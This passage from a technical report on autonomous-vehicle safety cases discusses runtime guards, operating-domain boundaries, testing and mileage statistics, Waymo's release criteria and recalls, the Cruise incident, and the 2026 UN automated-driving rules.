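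A safety argument can also be divided by parts of the development process instead of parts of the vehicle, as *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* does for Wayve's single network. The paper makes separate claims about requirements, product development and testing, and within these about matters such as the people involved and the methods they used. This gives reviewers plenty to examine, but claims about the process need support from results for the finished car, for the same reason that the sepsis policy needed a direct check of its doses.

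Published safety evidence for end-to-end driving is still limited. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey published in August 2026, finds that most papers report better benchmark scores and that formal guarantees are much less developed. A good benchmark score supports a claim about the scenarios in the benchmark, but serious crashes are too rare for most benchmarks to measure.

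A safety case therefore does not, in principle, have to separate understanding from deciding, because enough evidence about the whole vehicle could support the same top claim. The amount of evidence needed depends on how much harm a failure could cause. For a slow shuttle on a closed site, whole-system trials might be enough. For a car at motorway speed, the required failure rate is so low that a developer without the split would struggle to collect the evidence before deployment, and would have to expose the public to the risk to measure it.

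A developer can also keep the single network and add a guard that checks its proposed actions. According to the survey, practical systems will probably need such a guard. To check whether an action is safe, the guard usually needs its own picture of the surroundings, and an assessor can inspect that picture.

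## Runtime guards and leaving the operating domain

The fourth premise also requires the system to stay safe when it leaves its operating domain. Developers usually support this with a guard, a separate check that runs while the system operates and can block an action, replace it or move the system to a safer state. Inside the domain, a guard can also catch some bad decisions that the system makes because it misunderstands its surroundings.

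### A complex planner and a simple guard

In a guarded system, a complex planner proposes an action and a simpler guard checks it. For example, a car's planner might be a neural network that proposes a new path ten times a second. The guard checks each path against a few limits, such as the minimum gap in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), and lets the car follow the path if it is within them all. Otherwise the guard substitutes its own action, usually braking. The developer no longer has to show that the planner is always right, and can concentrate the strongest evidence on the guard, which is a much smaller program.

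Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a safety-case template for this architecture for the UK's defence laboratory. They apply it to a learned sensor, but point out that a guard can also protect a whole system. The template has four main claims:

- The learned component meets its own requirements.
- The guards detect when the system is about to leave a permitted envelope.
- A recovery action then brings the system back into the envelope.
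- These three claims together give the system the safety property it needs.

The permitted envelope is a region of operation that is safe, still useful, and easier to assure than the learned component itself. For a car following another, it could be every gap longer than the RSS minimum. An insulin pump has no comparable limit, because a guard can cap the dose to prevent an overdose, but a patient whose blood sugar is rising can come to harm from a dose well below the cap. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that nobody can build a guard on behaviour where the envelope is too hard to define.

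The envelope can also be too tight. The guard then intervenes so often that the system becomes less useful, and the interventions can themselves be dangerous, such as a needless stop in front of another car. Bloomfield and colleagues list overzealous guards among the defeaters of this argument, meaning specific reasons to doubt it. Another defeater is a guard that takes too long to finish its checks.

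### What guards monitor

Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish guards by what they monitor.

| Guard | What it monitors | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Conditions in which the component performs badly | A light sensor that keeps a drone from flying in the dark | A difficult condition that no sensor measures |
| Health | The component's internal state | A check that the answer stays the same when the image changes slightly | An answer that is stable but wrong |
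| Behaviour | The component's inputs and outputs | A speed limit that applies when the camera finds no traffic light where the map has one | A wrong value inside the permitted range |

These guards can all miss the same serious error. For example, a car's software might never recognise one pedestrian in 10,000. If the car meets that pedestrian in clear weather, the environment guard detects no problem. The health guard also passes, because the software still outputs "empty road" when the image changes slightly. The behaviour guard passes because the car is driving at a legal speed on a road the software has classified as empty.

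### Why the guards contain no machine learning

Bloomfield and colleagues use machine learning in the sensor but keep it out of the guards and the recovery software. The safety case relies on the guards more than on the sensor, so it needs stronger evidence for them. A learned guard would be more complex, engineers might be unable to verify its behaviour, and some traditional methods for building confidence would no longer work. They present keeping machine learning out of the guards as a reasonable design choice, not a rule. A developer who wants a learned guard could use only algorithms that engineers can verify, or argue from the guard's measured reliability instead of its correctness.

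The drawback of keeping machine learning out of the guard is that a simple program can't recognise a pedestrian in an image. It can compare a distance with a limit, but something else has to supply the distance. If the guard takes its list of objects from the learned perception software, it will also miss anyone left off that list. Using raw lidar or radar signals would avoid this but, as with predictive processing, could make the car brake for spray.

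### One in a million or one in 10,000

A guard is attractive because two modest failure rates can multiply into a very small one. Suppose one in 1,000 of the planner's proposals is unsafe and the guard misses one in 1,000 unsafe proposals. If the guard's misses are independent of the planner's mistakes, an unsafe action gets through once in a million proposals.

Now suppose that a tenth of the unsafe proposals come from a misperception that the guard shares. For example, the planner steers towards a pedestrian it has not detected, and the guard approves because it has not detected the pedestrian either. Such proposals make up one in 10,000, and all of them get through. The guard's other misses add less than one in a million, so the total is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than before.

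| Share of unsafe proposals that come from a shared misperception | Guard misses 1 in 1,000 of the rest | Guard misses 1 in 10,000 of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 910,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 99,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |

In the bottom row, a guard that is ten times better makes almost no difference. The developer would gain far more by giving the guard a different type of sensor, which Bloomfield and colleagues suggest along with a separate computer. They also allow the developer to acknowledge some dependence, justify an estimate of it and include it in the calculation.

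Two programs can fail together even if they share nothing. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain that some situations are hard for any program, so when one program fails, the situation is probably a hard one and the other is more likely to fail as well. Suppose one situation in 100 is hard, and the planner and the guard each fail in a tenth of the hard situations and no others. Each then fails in one situation in 1,000, and both fail in one in 10,000, even if their failures within the hard situations are independent.

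### A guard simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found that the two figures can legitimately be multiplied if the guard is so simple that it may contain no faults. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Its computerised protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The hard-wired backup does much less, and is simple enough that an engineer could plausibly claim its design has no faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a backup "possibly perfect", where "perfect" means that it will never have a critical failure because of its design, however long it operates.

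Their argument has four steps:

1. The combined system fails on a demand only if the complex part fails and the simple part is imperfect.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect guard fails every time the complex part does.
3. Whether the guard is perfect is a fixed property of its design. The failure of the complex part on one particular demand therefore gives no information about it.
4. The probability that both fail is then at most the probability that the complex part fails, multiplied by the probability that the guard is imperfect.

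If each probability is one in 1,000, the result is at most one in a million. Hard situations no longer invalidate the calculation, because a perfect guard handles those too. The developer also needs different evidence for the guard: a precise specification, a proof that the program meets it, and tests without a failure. Finding a single fault would disprove the claim that the guard is perfect.

The bound of one in a million is an average over the likely case where the guard is perfect and the unlikely case where it is useless. Every car in a fleet has the same guard, so a design fault would affect them all. The guard might then be no help at all, and the fleet's rate could be one in 1,000.

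Littlewood and Rushby also add a probability for problems common to both parts, such as a misunderstood requirement or a fault in a shared sensor. They suggest one in 100,000 as a plausible and conservative value. The total in the example is then about one in 91,000, and the common problems account for roughly 90% of it. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a guard that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*.

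This argument is weaker for a car than for a reactor because the car's guard shares sensors with the system it monitors. Nuclear protection systems can use physically different measurements, such as temperature in one channel and pressure in another, but a car's guard has to locate people and vehicles. Perfection in Littlewood and Rushby's sense covers the guard's whole design, not just its code, so a guard that correctly calculates a stopping distance from a false position isn't perfect. If the developer counts perception as part of the guard, the claim that the guard is perfect isn't credible. If the developer leaves it out, the shared misperceptions belong among the common problems. In the pedestrian example they contribute one in 10,000, ten times the value that Littlewood and Rushby suggest.

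On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because of a poor algorithm for removing spikes from data on the aircraft's angle to the airflow. Airbus uses diverse software in its flight controls, but this algorithm had no diverse backup.

At Sizewell B, either protection system can shut the reactor down, which makes a missed shutdown less likely and an unnecessary one more likely. Shutdown is a safe state for the reactor, but an unnecessary stop on a motorway may cause a crash, so a car's safety case has to limit the guard's false alarms as well as its misses.

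### Recognising the edge of the domain

A guard can keep a system inside its operating domain only if something detects the domain's boundary. Stage 7 of York's SACE guidance covers this, and Hawkins and colleagues divide the argument into three claims: the system detects when it is leaving its domain, has a strategy that keeps it sufficiently safe outside, and stays safe when it crosses the boundary in either direction.

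Sensors often can't measure the boundary of the operating domain directly. In one example, a car's domain has a maximum rain intensity, and the car estimates the intensity using the sensor for its automatic windscreen wipers. It treats the rain as too heavy when the wipers switch to their fast setting, which is acceptable because they switch before the rain reaches the limit. The boundary can also be vague. For example, an agricultural robot may work in rain but not in snow, and the rain gradually turns to sleet.

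Hawkins and colleagues recommend a safety margin. If a drone can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h, with gusts of up to 20 km/h, its software might apply a single limit of 12 km/h. This simpler rule allows for inaccurate sensors, but it also grounds the drone in some winds it could handle. The developer must also prevent the system from switching rapidly between "inside" and "outside" near the limit, for example by keeping its status as "outside" for a minimum time.

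To test whether a system recognises the boundary of its operating domain, developers consider what happens when it approaches the boundary from inside, crosses it, approaches it from outside and re-enters. In each case they ask whether the system could detect the boundary too early, too late or not at all, detect one that isn't there, or keep its conclusion for too long or too short a time. Tests can only sample a complicated boundary, so Hawkins and colleagues also expect simulation and analysis.

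### Crossing the boundary

At any moment a system is either inside or outside its domain, and either in control of itself or not.

| | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| The system is in control | Normal operation | Higher risk, which should be brief |
| The system is not in control | Autonomous operation may resume | Safe if someone took over in time |

Some moves between these states should never happen, such as switching on autonomous control outside the domain. Others are safe only at the right moment. Hawkins and colleagues describe a ship that can steer itself where a channel is wide enough. It could keep control for too long as the channel narrows, or give up control in a wide stretch when the crew isn't ready.

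Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to steer an automated car steadily after taking over. At 100 km/h, a car travels almost a kilometre in that time. People are also poor at monitoring a system that rarely needs them, and they lose the skills needed for the unusual situations that prompt a handover. A robotaxi may have nobody on board who can drive.

The system needs a minimum-risk strategy, which determines what it does outside its domain. The best strategy is often to return to the domain. An underwater vehicle that has sunk too deep can rise again, but a car caught in a sudden storm can't restore the conditions it was designed for. A drone blown out to sea must not carry out its usual landing. Satellites that lose contact with the ground switch to a safe mode, in which they point their solar panels at the sun and wait for commands. A car has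 no equally safe mode, because even when it has stopped, it has passengers inside and traffic around it.

Recognising the boundary doesn't help if the strategy for responding to it is inadequate. Sudden flooding is one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples of a condition outside a car's domain. In May 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo reported a defect in how its cars responded to flooding to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on faster roads a Waymo car that detected a flooded lane it might not be able to cross could slow down but still drive into the water. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps (NHTSA, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026).

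The deeper difficulty is that "outside the domain" includes everything the developer chose not to study. Hawkins and colleagues concede that developers can analyse only the outside conditions they can imagine. They add that the sensors must still give the system enough information about those conditions to manage the situation, although the developer selected and tested the sensors for conditions inside the domain.

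### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system can notice conditions that nobody listed by detecting inputs that differ from the training data. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a network that learns to give a confidence between 0 and 1 with each prediction. During training, the program scores a weighted average of the prediction and the right answer, using the confidence as the weight on the prediction. If the right answer is 1 and the network predicts 0.2, a confidence of 1 gives a scored value of 0.2, while a confidence of 0.25 gives 0.8 (one quarter of 0.2 plus three quarters of 1). A separate penalty for low confidence stops the network from giving low confidence every time, so it learns to do so where it is likely to be wrong.

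This confidence is not a probability, so engineers have to run tests to find the value that should trigger the guard, and repeat them whenever they change the network. The method also makes the guard less independent of the component, because it relies on a number that a learned network produces, even though the guard itself contains no machine learning. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that such a measure would be independent enough on its own. Another method alters the features that matter most to a classification, classifies each altered version, and measures how often the answer stays the same. This suits a health guard but not an environment guard, because a network can give the same wrong answer to every version of an unfamiliar image.

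These detectors also raise false alarms. SMIRK's anomaly detector rejected thousands of images of pedestrians, and the check on TaxiNet rejected 18% of the images. Even one false alarm per 1,000 images would be troublesome on the road, because at ten images a second it would interrupt a car every 100 seconds. The developer could require several flags in a row before the car responds, but that would delay its response to conditions that really are unfamiliar.

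Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of danger. A car can safely pass a bus painted in colours it has never encountered, and it can be in danger among objects that were all in its training data if the software doesn't interpret their arrangement correctly. Detecting unfamiliar inputs can therefore support the claim that a system recognises the edge of its domain, but it isn't enough to establish that claim.

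### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. In its recall report to NHTSA the following month, Cruise said the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and so ordered the car to pull out of traffic instead of staying where it was. Engineers who reviewed the crash for Cruise found that one of the car's cameras had her feet and lower legs in view until the final stop, but the software did not track her.

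In the template's terms, detection worked, because the software registered a collision and the car stopped, but the recovery claim failed. Bloomfield and colleagues leave that claim undeveloped because, they argue, recovery actions run on conventional software that traditional engineering can show to work. That is reasonable when the recovery action is always the same, such as cutting the power to a motor. But Cruise's software had to choose between staying and pulling over, and it based that choice on a wrong classification.

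A minimum-risk strategy is a set of decisions that needs the same analysis as any other. Pulling over is sensible after a light side impact, because a stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard, but it can kill a person who is under the car. Staying put needlessly is a less serious mistake, since it usually just blocks a lane. A developer who had compared the two mistakes in a decision table could have required the car to stay still after any collision unless it had positive evidence that nobody was underneath. Cruise's remedy was similar, with new software that would have kept the car stationary in the October crash.

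### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways from 11 November 2026. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a department spokesperson, who said the order was a response to Waymo's "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". Three cars had entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had apparently tried to get round highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide, which affected five of its 13 service areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

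Similar incidents had already led to a recall in the summer. Waymo describes them in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs for closed ramps and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributed the May incidents to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone.

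Those two causes undermine different claims. If a car did not recognise the zone, its understanding was at fault. If closed lanes are also outside its operating domain, SACE's claim that the system is aware of leaving its domain failed too. But if the car recognised the zone and entered it to avoid something else, it ranked the hazards wrongly, and a better cone detector would not have helped. The April incidents were clearly failures to recognise the zone. Waymo's "and/or" leaves the cause of the May incidents unclear.

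Waymo addressed both causes with software meant to recognise construction zones better and give them more suitable priority. It began installing the software on 16 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had it. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo's November recall documents list eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. The incidents disproved the claim that the June remedy was sufficient, whatever their individual causes.

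Part of that remedy also illustrates the problem of shared misperception. The new software slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. This helps if the car recognises the zone late, but not if it never does, because the safeguard depends on the same recognition. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones better. Advance notice of roadworks doesn't depend on the car's cameras, so it is closer to an independent guard, though it can't cover a lane that the police have just closed after a crash. A detector for unfamiliar inputs might not have helped either, since cones, signs and patrol cars are common on American roads.

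Rivers reports that at the end of November, Waymo had no final fix and had removed freeway driving from its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. This moves the edge of the operating domain from a line of cones, which a car has to recognise, to a freeway entrance, which it can find on a map. California's restriction lasts until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem. Another list of software changes would be weak evidence of that, because the June list already covered recognition and priorities.

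## Testing, road experience and the decision to deploy

The fifth premise is that tests and operation confirm the other four. Before a release, the developer can test the system in simulation, on a closed track and in supervised driving on public roads. Someone then has to decide whether the results are good enough to release it. After the release, evidence from the fleet may support that decision or give reason to reverse it.

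### Simulators, tracks and roads

In simulation, a developer can have a child run out from behind a parked van 10,000 times, varying the speed or angle slightly each time, without hurting anyone. But a programmer wrote the child's behaviour, so the runs can't show how real children behave. Track tests use a real car, with real sensors and brakes, and a dummy in place of the child. They test the physics, but they allow far fewer trials, and a track has little of the clutter of a street. Public roads contain things that nobody put on a list of scenarios, but dangerous events are rare there, and the developer can't repeat one to find out what went wrong.

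Simulation, track trials and road testing work best in combination. Engineers can check the simulator against measurements from track trials and use road recordings as scenarios to run in it. They can also take a recorded near miss and simulate what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. Hawkins and colleagues recommend "in-the-loop" simulation, in which real components of the system supply inputs to the simulator, because the resulting data are more likely to resemble what the system will receive in use.

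A simulator can be credible for one purpose but not for another. Suppose a car braking from 15 m/s on a wet track stops in 20 metres on average, the simulator predicts 19.4 metres, and the two never differ by more than 0.8 metres over 30 trials. If the simulated car stops 2 metres short of a pedestrian, that is good evidence that the real car would stop in time. If it stops only half a metre short, that is not good evidence, because the simulator's error can be larger than the margin. Neither result is evidence about braking on ice, since nobody compared the simulator with a real car on ice.

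The developer therefore has to check that the simulator calculates what its designers intended, compare its results with physical trials not used to tune it, and keep the simulated scenarios within the range of those trials. The comparison must also cover whatever the claim depends on. A simulator without camera images can test a planner, but if it gives the planner a perfect picture of the road, it tests only the third premise. To test the fourth, it has to add realistic errors, such as a pedestrian who disappears from the picture for half a second.

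Simulations of people are harder to validate than simulations of brakes, and Borg and colleagues found that different simulators can give different results for the same test. Regulators now treat the credibility of simulations as a separate topic. The guidance on automated driving from JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has an appendix on assessing the credibility of virtual testing tools.

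### What SACE asks for

The July 2026 revision of SACE reorganised the documents that a developer produces during verification. Hawkins and colleagues now ask for four:

- **The strategy** says whether the developer will use testing, mathematical proof or both, and how the activities add up to adequate verification.
- **The plan** lists the specific tests with their required results, or the properties to prove, and justifies why they are enough.
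- **The log** records what people actually did, when, who did it, what went wrong and how they fixed it.
- **The results** show whether the system met each safety requirement.

The plan has to justify the tests' coverage of the safety requirements, the features of the operating domain and their combinations, the operating scenarios, and edge cases, which are rare and hard to predict but potentially serious. For example, an office robot might be required to stop or change course at least 0.3 metres from an object. Twenty successful stops in front of a cardboard box on a dry floor would cover that requirement but little else. The developer would also need to test the robot with glass objects, on wet floors, with glass objects on wet floors, at blind corners, and perhaps with a parcel that falls off a trolley just ahead.

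The argument template needs three claims about each tested requirement: the system passed, the tests were sufficient, and the testing was trustworthy. The third claim depends partly on the test platform representing the real system well enough, so an inaccurate simulator would undermine it.

A proof covers every case in the model, but its value depends on the model's assumptions, as it did for the robot searching the rubble. Hawkins and colleagues advise developers of autonomous systems to use proofs with caution and combine them with tests.

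SACE does not specify how many tests are sufficient, so two developers could follow it and run very different numbers of tests. The test plan may also miss a hazard that the requirements omit, such as falling parcels. SACE's scope ends at deployment, but some of these omissions are discovered only later.

### Counting miles

If fatal crashes happen at a constant rate of r per mile, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−rn), which is about 5% when rn equals 3. After n miles without a fatal crash, a developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n.

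Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurs, the distance rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring a rate this low to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires about 96 deaths.

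These figures show why nobody can establish a low death rate before deployment by test driving alone. Less serious crashes happen more often, so establishing their rate takes fewer miles. If an event happens 100 times as often as a death, 2.75 million miles without that event are enough for the same comparison.

### Using what the developer already knows

The calculation above ignores the rest of the safety case. A developer with sound evidence for the first four premises has some reason to expect a low rate before the fleet has driven a mile. Bayesian statistics can combine that expectation with the mileage, but it normally requires a probability for every possible rate, and nobody can justify that much detail.

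Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bloomfield, Littlewood and others developed for safety-critical software, asks for less. The developer might state only a confidence q that the true rate is no higher than some ambitious goal g. Many different sets of probabilities fit that statement, and the method uses the least favourable one. To support the claim that the rate is no higher than a limit m, it assumes that a good system only just meets the goal and that a bad one is only just over the limit, where it is hardest to detect. After n miles without a death, the confidence in the claim is at least:

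C = qe^(−gn) / (qe^(−gn) + (1 − q)e^(−mn))

The table takes 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the limit and a tenth of that as the goal.

| Confidence beforehand that the system meets the goal | Miles without a death for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 94% | 20 million |

Strong prior evidence cuts the distance by more than two thirds. Weak prior evidence makes it longer than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, because the method includes the developer's doubts in the calculation. The 90% has to come from the hazard analysis, the perception tests and the rest of the argument, not from the developer's optimism, so the mileage adds to that argument but can't replace it.

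Both calculations assume that the system stays the same, but developers change their software often. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that the old version is within the limit and 90% confident that the new version is no more dangerous. If the two judgements are independent, they support only about 86% confidence in the new version. After a second update with the same doubt, the figure falls to 77%. The developer can recover the lost confidence with evidence about the change, such as the results of rerunning every earlier test. This is harder for a neural network than for a conventional program, because a small change to the network can alter its behaviour in situations unrelated to the change.

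### Waymo's criteria for a release

Someone has to weigh these different kinds of evidence and decide whether to deploy. Waymo has published the twelve criteria it considers before each release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes them in enough detail to show what the company examines, but leaves out the numerical targets.

Six of the criteria concern only how the car behaves.

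| Criterion | What Waymo examines | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts that other road users start | A reference model of driver behaviour |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, by severity | Adjusted rates for human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars | Target rates |
| Rules of the road | Test scores and rates of compliance | Minimum scores and targets |
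| Vulnerable road users | Events near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Targets that depend on the context |
| High severity | Foreseeable scenarios that could cause serious injury | Requirements for coverage and driving proficiency |

For collision avoidance, Waymo's reference model represents an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict. In each simulated scenario, the car does better than this driver, worse or equally well, depending on whether a collision happens and how severe it is. Waymo then grades scenarios in groups, which can hide a pattern of failures, as averages often do. If the car did better in 20 of a group's 100 scenarios and worse in five, the group could pass even if all five involved a child stepping out from behind a van. Favarò and colleagues separately examine events with vulnerable road users and look for clusters, which could expose such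 a pattern.

Waymo predicts collision risk from collisions and near misses in testing and past operations, together with simulations of how those events might have gone. It compares the predicted rate with the rates for human drivers and its own earlier releases, and considers how confident it can be in the calculation.

The criterion for impeded progress covers the harm a car can cause by stopping. Waymo measures improper stops near high-speed routes, cars that staff have to recover, and delays to other vehicles. It also estimates how much these events contribute to collisions. A car that braked for every object it was unsure about might do well on collision avoidance but should fail this criterion.

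Waymo's staff interpret traffic law and turn it into testable requirements. They then measure how often the cars comply in road driving or equivalent simulation, and study a sample of events individually. The high-severity criterion is based on how many of the foreseeable dangerous scenarios the tests cover and how quickly new ones turn up. A decline in new scenarios partly answers the objection that no list of scenarios is complete, but it can also happen because the cars keep driving the same streets.

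The other six criteria cover system safety analysis, cybersecurity, verification of requirements, software bugs, risk management and fleet monitoring. Several of these depend on whether people have finished a process properly. For example, Waymo rates each bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause, and the criterion is met when every bug in scope has been dealt with.

Each method has an owner, who reports on the release to a committee of senior leaders. The committee makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The board can also limit the release, for example by excluding dense fog, capping the fleet's total mileage, allowing fewer miles in a city with less familiar weather, or installing the software on part of the fleet first. These limits reduce the number of people exposed to a mistake in the prediction.

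Favarò and colleagues say that no criterion formally outranks the others and that a single failing indicator seldom decides whether a release goes ahead, though individual events have blocked releases. People at Waymo make the final judgement qualitatively, which is probably unavoidable because nobody has a formula for adding a cybersecurity weakness to a rate of improper stops. But without the targets, an outsider can't tell whether Waymo's criteria are strict or whether a particular release met them. A separate team writes the safety case and another independent reviewer checks it for bias, but both work for Waymo.

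### What the fleet's crash record shows

Waymo publishes the crash rates of its driverless cars and compares them with benchmarks for human drivers on surface streets. It gives separate results for crashes that cause any injury, cause a serious injury or deploy an airbag. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

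Chance accounts for little of the uncertainty in that figure. For example, if human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance, Waymo would have had 180, and random variation of about 26 crashes either way would put the reduction between 79% and 85%. An unfair comparison could distort the figure more, but the advantage would disappear only if the human benchmark were more than five times too high.

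The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the average rate Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected in 270 million miles. Even if the fleet had caused none, the 95% upper limit on its death rate would be 1.1, which is no better than that average. Deaths are also hard to attribute. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stationary vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a man in another car died. Counting one such death would raise the limit to about 1.8.

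In September 2026, Philip Koopman, who worked on the extended formula for safe following distance, objected to the conclusion that robotaxis are safer than human drivers. Several of his objections concern what robotaxi mileage measures.

One objection to relying on Waymo's 270 million miles is that the software kept changing, so no single version drove them all. Favarò and colleagues reply in part that Waymo uses data from earlier releases only where they are still relevant to the car's behaviour, and checks each release for regressions. A long run of good results across many versions is also evidence that the company's release process works, though the next version could still be an exception.

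Koopman also points out that remote staff help the cars, so the record reflects both the software and the staff. It can still support a claim about the whole service, and Waymo's criteria cover remote assistance. A safety case for the whole service has to include the number of cars per assistant, the quality of the connection and the assistants' mistakes. If the fleet grew tenfold and the staff only doubled, the old record would be weaker evidence for the expanded service.

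Choosing a human baseline is also difficult. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* explains that a fair comparison has to control for location, traffic and weather, among other things. Koopman adds that some benchmarks come from the pandemic, when driving was unusual. The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used. One report on New York concluded that robotaxis could cause more deaths and serious injuries than the for-hire vehicles they would replace, but Miller (2026) rejects that conclusion.

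Empty robotaxis bias injury comparisons, because a car with nobody inside has no occupant to injure, while a human-driven car always has a driver. Suppose 40% of a fleet's miles are empty and half of all injury crashes hurt only people in the car itself. A fleet that drove exactly like people would then have 20% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Correcting for this would change an 82% reduction in injury crashes to about 78%, which would not alter the conclusion about injuries. Airbag deployments are a useful check because they depend less on whether anyone is inside.

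Crash data also omit some of the harm that robotaxis cause. If a robotaxi brakes unnecessarily and two vehicles behind it collide without touching it, the crash may never appear in the robotaxi's record. Waymo's criterion for impeded progress addresses this risk before release, but the published comparison with human drivers does not measure it.

Koopman's objections about scale are harder to answer. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, he expects every tenfold increase in a fleet to turn a new set of rare events into real problems. An event that happens once in 100 million miles may never happen to a small fleet, but it happens about once a week on average to a fleet that drives 100 million miles a week. Expanding to a new city can also add new hazards. Limits on mileage and gradual expansion help, as long as the company learns from the early events before it grows again.

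The objections therefore only slightly weaken the finding that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes, but they weaken claims about deaths, new cities or other companies much more. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could analyse Waymo's record only because Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage. Other companies do not, and the federal crash database does not include mileage, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. Scanlon, a safety researcher at Waymo, also notes that for some technologies only the developers have the necessary information.

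### The school buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be about to cross. In autumn 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus and then drove round the front of it while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. In November, the school district in Austin, Texas, told Waymo that its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times since the start of the school year. At least five of those violations happened after Waymo updated its software to correct the problem. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles over the same behaviour.

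Waymo's low rate of injury crashes could not have revealed that its cars were passing stopped school buses. Suppose each violation has a one in 5,000 chance of hitting a child. After 20 violations, the chance that any child has been hit is only about 0.4%. A company that waited for a collision before correcting the problem might allow thousands more violations.

Dividing the nineteen violations by millions of miles driven can also hide the mistake, because the cars met a stopped school bus on only a tiny fraction of those miles. The useful figure is the share of these encounters in which the car failed to stop. Favarò and colleagues allow either measure in their criterion for the rules of the road, so a developer has to choose the one that fits the rule.

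There is reason to treat a robotaxi fleet's illegal passes of school buses differently from those of human drivers, even if human drivers commit them more often per encounter, because every car with the same software may repeat the same wrong decision. The company can also correct every car at once, which is an advantage over human drivers, but violations continued after the first update, so it needs evidence that the correction works. The repeated entries into closed freeway lanes in 2026 raised the same problem.

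Koopman expects society to judge robotaxis incident by incident, regardless of the overall statistics. Yoshida and Koopman, in *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, call lower crash rates "table stakes", meaning they are necessary but not enough to show that the vehicles are safe. An acceptance criterion can reflect this by limiting both the total risk and, separately, particular dangerous decisions. Fewer rear-end collisions then could not make up for passing stopped school buses.

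### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted two matching sets of rules for automated driving systems. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries in a separate agreement, including the United States.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the rules centre on a safety case and set no single performance figure that every vehicle must reach. They have four main parts, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), on a site that tracks vehicle regulation, and to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*:

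- **Safety management.** The manufacturer needs an audited system for managing safety over the whole life of the automated driving system.
- **Tests.** It has to use simulation, track tests and real-world driving, and its test environments, including virtual ones, must meet criteria for credibility.
- **Safety case.** It must document that the system can safely perform the entire driving task without unreasonable risk.
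- **Monitoring.** It must keep measuring and reporting how the vehicles perform after deployment. Each vehicle also needs a device that stores safety-relevant data.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) adds that the safety case must contain claims, arguments and evidence, as York's does. A national approval authority reviews it under Regulation 185, and a designated assessor may review it under the global regulation. Waymo's internal process lacks this review from outside the company.

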